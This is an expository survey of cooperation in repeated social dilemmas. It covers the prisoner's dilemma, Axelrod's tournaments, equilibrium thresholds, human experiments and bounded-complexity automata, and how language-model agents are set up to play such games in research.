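# Cooperation in repeated social dilemmas among agents of limited rationality, and how to study trust and reciprocity in language-model agents

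## Social dilemmas, repeated play and language-model agents

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting in its own interest, but all would be better off if all cooperated. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two industrial nations with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces such situations to a few numbers. Economists, psychologists and biologists have used these simplified versions for about seventy-five years to study when self-interested parties cooperate.

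More recently, researchers have used the same games to study large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a language model whose replies are carried out as actions, so a word it writes can count as a move in a game or as a payment.

### A single round

In the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied social dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player receives T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, or S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector.

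| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R: 3 points each | S: 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | T: 5 for you, 0 for the other | P: 1 point each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. Two players who both reason this way end with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

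Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this trap. For repeated play, theorists add a second condition, 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5). Without it, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, taking turns gives each player 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

### A hundred rounds in 1950

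According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later came up with the name and the story of two prisoners, each tempted to inform on the other, for an audience of psychologists.

In January of that year Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play one hundred rounds for pennies. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned the less favoured player $0.50 and the other $1.00, and constant mutual defection would have earned them $0 and $0.50. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they actually earned $0.40 and $0.65. *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a course-project page, adds that the less favoured player cooperated 68 times and the other 78 times.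 Only one combination of outcomes fits both the earnings and these counts: 60 rounds of mutual cooperation, 14 of mutual defection, and 26 in which one player exploited the other. The less favoured player, who resented the unequal payoffs, was the exploiter in 18 of those 26.

Standard theory predicts no cooperation at all. Both players knew that round 100 was the last, and nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both should defect in it. But if both will defect in round 100 whatever happens earlier, there is no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first, and game theorists call it backward induction. Alchian and Williams applied it only to about the last two rounds. They cooperated from round 83 to round 98, then one of them defected in round 99 and both did in round 100.

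Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not settle on Nash equilibria. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference" principle to supplement the theory. John Nash objected that they had tested one long game rather than a hundred separate ones. In a long game, a strategy is a complete plan that includes reactions to the other player's moves. He gave the example of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting in every later round. He wrote that two players who both follow this plan are very nearly in equilibrium over a hundred rounds, and exactly in equilibrium if neither knows when the game will stop. He added that an experiment on separate games should rotate partners and hide the other players' choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comment but kept their own interpretation. Nash was right about the theory,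 and experimenters still rotate partners as he suggested.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A strategy is a complete plan, so people can write their strategies down and a computer can play them out. The political scientist Robert Axelrod did this around 1980 with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament, for which 14 scholars who had worked on the game submitted programs and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

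Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average score of 504. Submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The top eight places all went to "nice" programs, which are never the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the ninth program averaged only 401. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore any single opponent, because it never receives T more often than it has already received S. It won on total points by getting most of its opponents to cooperate.

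*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) explains that the 62 entrants to the second tournament knew all this. This time they did not know how long a match would last. The rules stated that each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the match, so the continuation probability (δ, the chance of another round) was 0.99654 and the median match length was 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it starts no unnecessary conflict, answers a defection at once, forgives after answering, and behaves clearly enough for others to adapt to it. He concluded that egoists can cooperate without messages or a central authority if they are likely enough to meet again (how likely depends on the payoffs).

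Later work has weakened the case for tit-for-tat. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) reused the scores from the first tournament and changed only the format. They split the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these contests and the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When they counted matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last. They also cite an older experiment in which cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent across seven sets of prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so cooperation depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

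Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat, the original winner, won about 63 per cent of the repetitions. In a field of 272 strategies, however, the best of Axelrod's original entries, which was not tit-for-tat, finished sixteenth, behind programs mostly produced by automated training. Because tit-for-tat does well among opponents that are mostly cooperative and quick to retaliate, it is a useful opponent and benchmark in a study of language models, but a poor definition of correct play.

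### Seven strategies

Experiments use fixed rules like these as opponents so that every model faces the same behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen such rules in its cooperation games, including the first six below. The seventh, Forgiver, comes from evolutionary game theory.

| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
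| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the other's previous move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperate | As tit-for-tat, but cooperate after a defection with some fixed probability |
| GRIM | Cooperate | Cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for good |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Repeat the last move if it earned T or R; switch if it earned P or S |
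| Forgiver | Cooperate | Answer a defection with one defection, then cooperate again whatever the other did meanwhile |

GRIM is Nash's 1950 strategy. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the other player defects, but the probability varies between studies, so the name alone does not define the strategy. The probability is 10 per cent in the 2026 study of language models and about a third in one of Knight and colleagues' tournaments. This generosity helps when players sometimes make the wrong move by accident.

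The table shows how much the rules differ when played against a player that always defects. C is cooperation, D is defection, and the named strategy's move and points come first.

| Round | Tit-for-tat v. always defect | Points | Win-stay lose-shift v. always defect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D | 0, 5 |
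| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 5 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| Total | | 4, 9 | | 2, 17 |

The defector exploits tit-for-tat only once and finishes with 9 points, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have had 15 each. Win-stay lose-shift treats the 1 point from mutual defection as a loss and goes back to cooperating, which gives the defector another 5. Over an even number of rounds the defector averages 3 points a round, the same as for mutual cooperation, so at these payoffs it has no incentive to switch to cooperation. GRIM would have made the same five moves as tit-for-tat, and Forgiver the same as win-stay lose-shift, so an experimenter who sees a model play only against a constant defector cannot tell the strategies in either pair apart.

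### Reciprocity, reputation and trust

All the conditional strategies in the table are forms of direct reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who have cooperated with you. For example, a woman waters her neighbour's plants in July because the neighbour watered hers in June. Indirect reciprocity is cooperating with those known to have cooperated with others, as when people help a man move house because he has helped many of their neighbours, though never them. It depends on reputation, which is information about someone's past conduct that reaches people who have not met them, such as an online seller's star rating. Trust is making oneself vulnerable in the expectation of a return. A householder who pays a builder in advance shows trust, and the builder who then does the work shows trustworthiness.

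Axelrod argued that "the foundation of cooperation is not really trust, but the durability of the relationship." A player may cooperate simply because the other would retaliate, so a high rate of cooperation is not necessarily a sign of trust. An experiment on trust therefore needs a situation in which one side moves first and can lose by doing so.

### Limited reasoners

Backward induction is hard because a player must carry the argument through a hundred steps and believe that the other player will do the same. Nash thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason through properly. He expected people to play as if the end were unknown, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness" near the close, and the 1950 data look much like that.

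Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, developed this kind of observation into a general position in the 1950s. Economic theory had assumed that people know every option, foresee every consequence and pick the best option. Simon argued that real people have incomplete knowledge, imperfect memory and little capacity for calculation. They often stop at the first option that meets some standard they have set, which he called satisficing. He called decision-making within these limits bounded rationality. The limits need not hurt players in a social dilemma, since Alchian and Williams earned $1.05 between them where two perfect reasoners would have earned $0.50.

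### How a language model plays

In Axelrod's second tournament, as Knight and colleagues describe, the master program gave an entry six numbers each turn: the other player's last move, the entry's own last move, the turn number, both running scores and a random number. The entry returned 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Researchers run a language model in much the same way, except that its input and output are text.

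*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) gives an example of such a text. The study used open models from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families over 100 rounds. The prompt, the text given to the model, described the situation, the two actions, the points for each combination and the aim of scoring as much as possible. It called the actions Blue and Yellow and left out the name of the game, to weaken associations a model might have with it. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which made defection slightly less tempting than in Axelrod's version. The prompt also described the player as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", which instructs the model to act with bounded rationality but differs from a limit the model actually has.

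The model writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If "Blue" has probability 0.8 and "Yellow" 0.2, the same prompt will produce "Yellow" about once in five tries, so a single reply is weak evidence of how often the model would choose each action. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, draws those steps in the same way, so two runs may reach different moves by different arguments. A small program then finds the chosen action in each player's reply, looks up the points and prepares the next prompt.

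The model's internal settings stay fixed during the game, and it has no record of round 1 when round 2 begins unless the program includes one in the new prompt, such as "In round 1 you chose Blue, the other player chose Yellow and you received 0 points." Without such lines, round 50 looks like round 1, and even tit-for-tat is impossible because there is no previous move to copy. The experimenter therefore decides how much the agent remembers. In one condition of the October study, the model played against the same player throughout. In the other, the experimenters told a model with memory that its opponent would change between rounds and gave it no history of any particular opponent. This closely resembles the rotation that Nash proposed in 1950.

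Memory of one match can also carry over into the next by mistake. While restoring the old tournament code, Knight and colleagues found that Champion, which had originally finished second, did not reset its count of the other player's cooperative moves between matches. With the fault corrected, it finished twelfth, but we can no longer tell whether the fault affected the original ranking. The same error occurs in a language-model experiment if an old match is left in the prompt, because the model may treat a past opponent's defections as the present opponent's.

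## Choosing the game and working out what fully rational players would do

A study of cooperation begins with choosing a game, because a player can cooperate in one social dilemma for reasons that don't apply in another. Six games cover most of the questions researchers want to answer.

| Game | The choice | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | Reciprocity in a pair |
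| Public goods game | Keep your money, or pay it into a pot that grows and goes to everyone in equal shares | Free-riding in a group |
| Trust game | One player invests or not; the other shares the returns or keeps them | Willingness to be vulnerable |
| Donation game | Pay a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b, or do nothing | Reputation |
| Traveler's dilemma | Name a price, knowing that the lower price earns a bonus | Depth of reasoning |
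| Stag hunt | Join a hunt that needs both players, or hunt alone | A control: cooperation is already an equilibrium |

Reciprocity is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, since each player has only one other player to respond to. In a public goods game, a player who punishes a free-rider by no longer contributing also hurts everyone who did contribute. A model that sustains cooperation in pairs may therefore still fail to do so in a group.

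The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. It suits studies of reputation because the giver and the receiver need never meet again, which removes direct repayment as a motive. The prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, has the same structure. Its payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 2. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lack this structure, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 points against a cooperator but by 1 against a defector.

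In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can find its best move without considering what the other player will do. An investor in the trust game has to reason one step further, because investing is profitable only if the other player shares. The investor must first recognize that the other player always earns more by keeping everything.

The traveler's dilemma lengthens this chain. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. If both name $5, each gets $5, but naming $4 against $5 earns $6, and naming $4 never earns less than naming $5 would. A rational player therefore rules out $5. The same reasoning then rules out $4 and then $3, so both players end up at $2. A player's choice doesn't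 reliably show how far they reasoned, though, because a player who names $4 may have stopped after one step, or may have worked through every step and expect the other player to name $5.

Lowering T from 5 to 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 into a stag hunt. Each player now does best by matching the other's move, since cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 rather than the 2 from defecting, and defecting on a defector earns 1 rather than the 0 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria. A model that defects here has nothing to gain from exploiting its partner, so it must either doubt that the partner will cooperate or have misread the payoffs. Without this control, an experimenter could mistake that doubt or misreading for selfishness in the prisoner's dilemma.

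### A match with a known last round

A three-round prisoner's dilemma illustrates backward induction. In round 3, defecting dominates and each player earns 1 point. In round 2, both players expect that 1 point whatever they do now. Adding it to every payoff changes 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 4, 2 and 1, and defecting still dominates. In round 1, they expect 2 points from the remaining rounds, so the payoffs become 7, 5, 3 and 2, and defecting dominates again. Each player finishes with 3 points, whereas cooperating in every round would have earned each of them 9.

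*Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, gives the general result that if a single round has only one Nash equilibrium, a match of known length has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players repeat that outcome every round. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the match could reach, including points that follow a mistake. This requirement excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. The result does not apply to the stag hunt, which has two equilibria in a single round.

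The argument also requires that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If players have some doubt about this, cooperation can be rational in a long enough match, as Kreps and colleagues proved in 1982.

### A match that may end at any time

Experimenters usually avoid a known last round by letting chance end the match, as Axelrod did in his second tournament. If the match continues after each round with probability δ, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 rounds at δ = 0.5 and 10 rounds at δ = 0.9. After any round, a player can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds.

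Suppose the other player uses GRIM. Defecting earns 5 points now instead of 3, a gain of 2, but then 1 point instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if the player expects at least one more round on average, which happens when δ is at least 1/2. For other payoffs, defecting brings no net gain when the immediate gain, T − R, is no larger than the expected later loss, (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ). This rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

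Two GRIM players are then in a Nash equilibrium. For the equilibrium to be subgame perfect as well, a player must also defect permanently after its own accidental defection, because its partner will never cooperate again.

Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ than GRIM. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) as the condition under which always defecting doesn't pay against either strategy. But tit-for-tat forgives, so an opponent can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and then defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Over each pair of rounds, alternating earns 5 points now and nothing in the next round, while cooperating earns 3 now and, with probability δ, 3 more. Alternating therefore doesn't pay if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

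At δ = 0.6, for example, a player facing tit-for-tat expects 7.5 points from always cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and 7.8 from alternating between defecting and cooperating. An experimenter who saw a model alternate might think it was confused, even though alternating earns the most of the three.

Two tit-for-tat players also take turns exploiting each other from then on if one defects by accident. When δ is above 2/3, the player due to retaliate would do better to let the defection pass. The threat of retaliation that sustains the equilibrium is therefore not credible, and the equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

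Both calculations assume that the players know each other's strategies. In practice a player has to guess. Suppose δ is 0.75, so the average match lasts four rounds, and suppose the only two strategies are GRIM and always defecting. A player can expect these totals:

| | The other plays GRIM | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You play GRIM | 12 | 3 |
| You always defect | 8 | 4 |

Repetition has turned the game into a stag hunt, with two equilibria instead of one, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. GRIM earns more on average if the chance of meeting another GRIM player is above 1 in 5.

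One of two strategies is risk-dominant if it does better against a player who is equally likely to use either. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, GRIM and always defecting do equally well against such a player when 3 + δ = 6 − 4δ, so GRIM becomes risk-dominant at δ = 0.6. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) used a set of axioms to derive a threshold stricter than the usual equilibrium condition, and found that it predicted people's behavior well in an experiment.

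| Lowest δ at which... | Formula | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM is an equilibrium | (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium | The larger of (T − R)/(R − S) and GRIM's threshold | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| GRIM is risk-dominant against always defecting | (T + P − S − R)/(T − S) | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In a donation game, the first two formulas both reduce to c/b. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) also gives c/b as the lowest δ at which generous tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a large population.

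The lowest workable δ depends on how players punish defection. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) computes this threshold for five games, but for the prisoner's dilemma it uses GRIM as a simpler stand-in for the limited punishment in its code. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.5 under GRIM. It rises to about 0.62 if both players defect for two rounds after a defection and then return to cooperation. If they defect for only one round, no δ below 1 is high enough.

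### The folk theorem

Repeated games have many more equilibria than these, as the folk theorem shows. Game theorists knew the theorem in the 1950s before anyone published it. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) states it for games with two players and two actions. If the players can reach a pair of average payoffs by some pattern of play, and the pair gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round does, then some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages when δ is close enough to 1. The players follow the pattern, and if either departs from it, they play the single-round equilibrium for good.

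In the running example, any reachable pair of averages qualifies if both are above 1 point. Steady cooperation gives each player 3 points, and taking turns gives each 2.5. A lopsided arrangement also qualifies, in which one player always cooperates while the other defects every third round, so they average 2 and about 3.7 points. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is 1 point a round.

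Universal defection also remains an equilibrium at every δ, because cooperating with a player that always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change what that player does later. The theorem therefore shows that rational players can cooperate, but gives no reason to expect that they will. If a model defects against an unknown partner at δ = 0.9, this is not necessarily a mistake, since defecting can be the best response to a pessimistic prediction of the partner's play. The game has a best answer to compare with the model's play only when the experimenter fixes the opponent's strategy and tells the model what it is.

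### What people do

Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people reach, so experiments are needed to find out. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018) is a survey that pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. About two thirds of the choices came from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had co-written, but the main results also held in the data from the other papers.

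People in these experiments played one match after another, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the survey's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a match, for payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in the October 2026 study of open language models.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
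| Fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

A much longer expected future raises cooperation by only 13 percentage points in the first match, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. Experiments from the 1970s and 1980s had found only weak effects of repetition, which Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute to participants playing a single match for each combination of δ and payoffs. A language model with no record of earlier matches is always playing its first match, so the first row is the fairer comparison for it.

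People cooperate more in games that meet the equilibrium threshold. By the seventh match, 49 per cent of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it could not. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, also found that cooperation falls to low levels with experience where it is not an equilibrium.

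Players may not cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Suppose T, R and P stay at 5, 3 and 1 while S drops from 0 to −15. GRIM's threshold is still 0.5, because S does not appear in its formula, but the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9. When 20 people played a game equivalent to this one at δ = 0.75, almost nobody was cooperating by the seventh match, because players lost too much by cooperating even once with a defector.

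Risk dominance predicts cooperation better, but not perfectly. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, 56 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh match, compared with 16 per cent where it was not. But in some of the risk-dominant games, only about a third cooperated. Cooperation became common only when it was worthwhile even for a player with very little confidence that the other would cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a GRIM player is at least 50 per cent at δ = 0.6, 20 per cent at δ = 0.75 and 6 per cent at δ = 0.9.

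Experience probably works by changing this confidence. People were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, although they were usually about to play someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a 15-round match than after a 5-round one, although match length was random.

Most people used simple strategies. At δ = 0.75 with payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0, the survey reports estimates of 40 per cent playing tit-for-tat, 30 per cent always defecting, 21 per cent playing GRIM and 9 per cent playing a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. These estimates come from only 22 people, but the first three strategies accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey gives estimates. Win-stay lose-shift was never common. Tit-for-tat was popular even though its threat is not credible,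 so people's play only partly supports the theory. They punish defection, but often in ways that fully rational players would not.

Kindness explains little of the cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which people played both repeated games and a dictator game, where one person decides how much money to give another. Generosity in the dictator game correlated with cooperation in the repeated games only where cooperation was not an equilibrium. A study that looks for something like generosity in a model should therefore set δ below GRIM's threshold, because self-interest is enough to explain cooperation above it.

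Players' skill and their inclination to cooperate can also vary separately. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against robots. Cognitive differences predicted how close they came to optimal play, and non-cognitive differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation.

### Setting the rules of the match

If players know which round is last, the study tests whether a model carries backward induction through and how early it starts to defect. If they don't know, both cooperation and defection can be rational. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared matches of both kinds with the same expected length and found more cooperation when chance decided the end. It is easy to set a known end by accident. If a prompt gives a 90 per cent chance of another round but also a maximum of 20 rounds, players know that round 20, if reached, is the last, and the backward-induction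 argument for defection applies in full.

The values of δ determine which thresholds a study can test, and a study needs more than one value to distinguish a model that responds to the future from one that always cooperates. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a study could use 0.4, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, 0.55, where it is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 0.9, where it is both. A single-round condition gives a useful baseline. Tewolde and colleagues found in 2026 that all six models they tested, including models from the Gemini 3 family, always defected in single-round dilemmas, so repetition could increase cooperation considerably from that baseline.

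Random endings also make matches vary widely in length. At δ = 0.9, one match in ten stops after the first round and about one in 25 goes beyond 30 rounds. Researchers can draw the lengths in advance and give every model the same set, which removes one source of chance differences. They can also have models play in blocks of fixed length, reveal only at the end of each block whether the match had already stopped, and count only the points earned up to the stopping point. Asking the model how many rounds it expects is also worthwhile. When Dal Bó asked people this at δ = 0.75, where the right answer is 4, the average guess was 3.81.

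In theory only the ratios between payoff differences matter, so multiplying every payoff by ten or adding a constant changes none of the thresholds. People seem to behave this way too. One experiment in the survey found the same level of cooperation with payoffs stated in cents as in dollars. Changing S alone, however, can change a threshold, as the −15 example shows.

The wording of the aim also matters, because the thresholds assume that players maximise their expected total. A player told to maximise its average per round has more reason to defect at the start, since the first round may be the whole match. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, GRIM would then need a δ of about 0.72 instead of 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise against paying people for one randomly chosen round, which would create the same incentive.

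All these thresholds also assume that the same two players stay together for the whole match. If partners change every round, a defector can escape retaliation by the person it exploited. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if everyone who suffers a defection starts defecting, so that defection spreads through the group and eventually reaches the player who began it. People rarely sustain cooperation this way. In a 2009 experiment by Duffy and Ochs, with payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, anonymous members of groups of 6 or 14 met at random each round. Their cooperation soon fell to roughly the level of single-round games, while cooperation in fixed pairs rose slightly.

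Information about past conduct can make up for some of this. In another experiment from 2009, by Camera and Casari, groups of four could see who had done what. In round 2, people cooperated with 89 per cent of new partners who had cooperated with someone else in round 1, and with 62 per cent of those who had defected on someone else. When the partner was the same person as in round 1, the figures were 96 and 40 per cent, so people reacted more strongly to how they themselves had been treated. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise stresses that how far a large population can cooperate depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other and how they can reward or punish. A study with changing partners therefore has to specify what each player learns about the others, because two studies with the same payoffs and δ can be testing different games if their players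 learn different things.

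## Predicting play when memory, computation or knowledge is limited

Fully rational players defect throughout a match of known length, but people seldom do. Alchian and Williams cooperated until almost the end of their hundred rounds in 1950, and many later experiments had similar results. In the 1980s theorists began to ask how small a change to the standard assumptions would make this cooperation rational. In their models, players had limited memory, received lower payoffs for using complicated strategies, could ignore small gains, or were slightly unsure about each other. These explanations differ in when the first defection should come, so experimenters can use its timing to choose between them.

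### Players with little memory

Nobody plays a repeated game by searching through every possible strategy, because even a short match has too many. A strategy for a ten-round match has to specify a move for every sequence of moves that the other player might have made so far. There are 1,023 such sequences and therefore 2^1023 strategies, or around 10^308 according to Lindgren and Verendel (2013) in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Neyman writes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a hundred rounds, the number of strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

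People rely on simple rules, which game theorists model as finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, one of which is its starting state. Each state specifies one move. The next state depends only on the current state and the other player's last move, so the number of states measures how much the machine can remember.

A machine that always cooperates needs one state. Tit-for-tat, GRIM, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver each need two, a state C in which they cooperate and a state D in which they defect. All four start in C, stay there while the other player cooperates, and move to D when the other player defects. They differ only in when, if ever, they return to C.

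| | In D, and the other cooperates | In D, and the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Go to C | Stay in D |
| GRIM | Stay in D | Stay in D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Stay in D | Go to C |
| Forgiver | Go to C | Go to C |

There are no other ways to fill in such a row, so these are all the two-state machines that start by cooperating and answer a first defection with a defection.

Suppose a match lasts ten rounds and the partner plays GRIM. Cooperating throughout earns 30 points. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. To carry out this plan, a machine has to count rounds using its own states, because the partner's move is the same in every round. If the machine returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same cooperative moves and never reach the defection. It therefore needs ten states, nine for cooperating and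 one for defecting.

A machine with nine states can delay defection until round 9 at the latest. Against GRIM, defecting from then on earns 5 points in round 9 and 1 in round 10, the same total as earning 3 in each round by cooperating. Two GRIM players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium if neither can use more than nine states. With eight states or fewer, the best available defection loses 2 points compared with cooperating.

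In Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), players still maximise their payoffs and know everything about the game, but their strategies can have only limited complexity. According to Aaronson's summary in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), cooperation becomes an equilibrium when both players have at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds. Backward induction fails because it relies on strategies that neither player can carry out.

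The equilibrium also depends on how the players punish. A five-state machine can cooperate four times, defect once and repeat, which means defecting in rounds 5 and 10. Against tit-for-tat, it loses 3 points in round 6 but gains 2 in each of rounds 5 and 10, for a total of 31, one more than if it always cooperated. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore not in equilibrium in a ten-round match if five states are available, even though five states are too few to count to ten. Against GRIM, the same machine scores only 18 points.

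### Larger machines

Cooperation can survive even when both machines have far more than N states, although a machine with more than N states can count to N. Neyman shows that for any whole number k, if the match is long enough and both machines have between N^(1/k) and N^k states, some equilibrium gives each player within 1/k of the payoff from steady cooperation. Players in these equilibria pick their machines at random. With k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range is ten to a billion states and the average payoff is at least 2.67 points a round. However, the theorem does not give the length at which it starts to apply, so 1,000 rounds may be too few.

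Cooperation does collapse when the machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds. According to Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that if both players' machines have at least 2^(N−1) states in a game of N rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. The threshold is 512 states for ten rounds and about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred.

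Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also proved a result in the other direction, which requires only one player to be limited. For any small loss ε, if one player has fewer than 2^(cN) states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)) and N is the number of rounds, then a long enough match has an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε per round. With ε = 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 230 million states. With 100 rounds it is fewer than seven, a much stricter limit than the simple counting argument requires. Results about very long matches can therefore be uninformative about matches of the length used in experiments, and Aaronson lists this problem among the common criticisms of complexity theory.

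Memory can also be limited by how far back a player can look. Under what Neyman calls bounded recall, a player chooses each move based only on what both players did in the last m rounds. Limiting recall does not rank players in the same order as limiting the number of states. A player that recalls five rounds can distinguish 4^5 = 1,024 recent histories, far more than the ten states of the machine above. But if both players have cooperated throughout, it cannot tell round 7 from round 10, because the previous five rounds look the same. It would need to recall nine rounds to do what the ten-state machine does.

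### Players who pay for complexity

Players may be able to use complicated strategies, but these take longer to learn and offer more chances for mistakes. Ariel Rubinstein introduced a model of players who prefer simplicity in 1986 and developed it with Dilip Abreu in 1988. Each player chooses a machine to carry out its strategy. Players care first about their average payoff, and between two machines that earn the same they prefer the one with fewer states. The matches have no last round, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of preferring simplicity.

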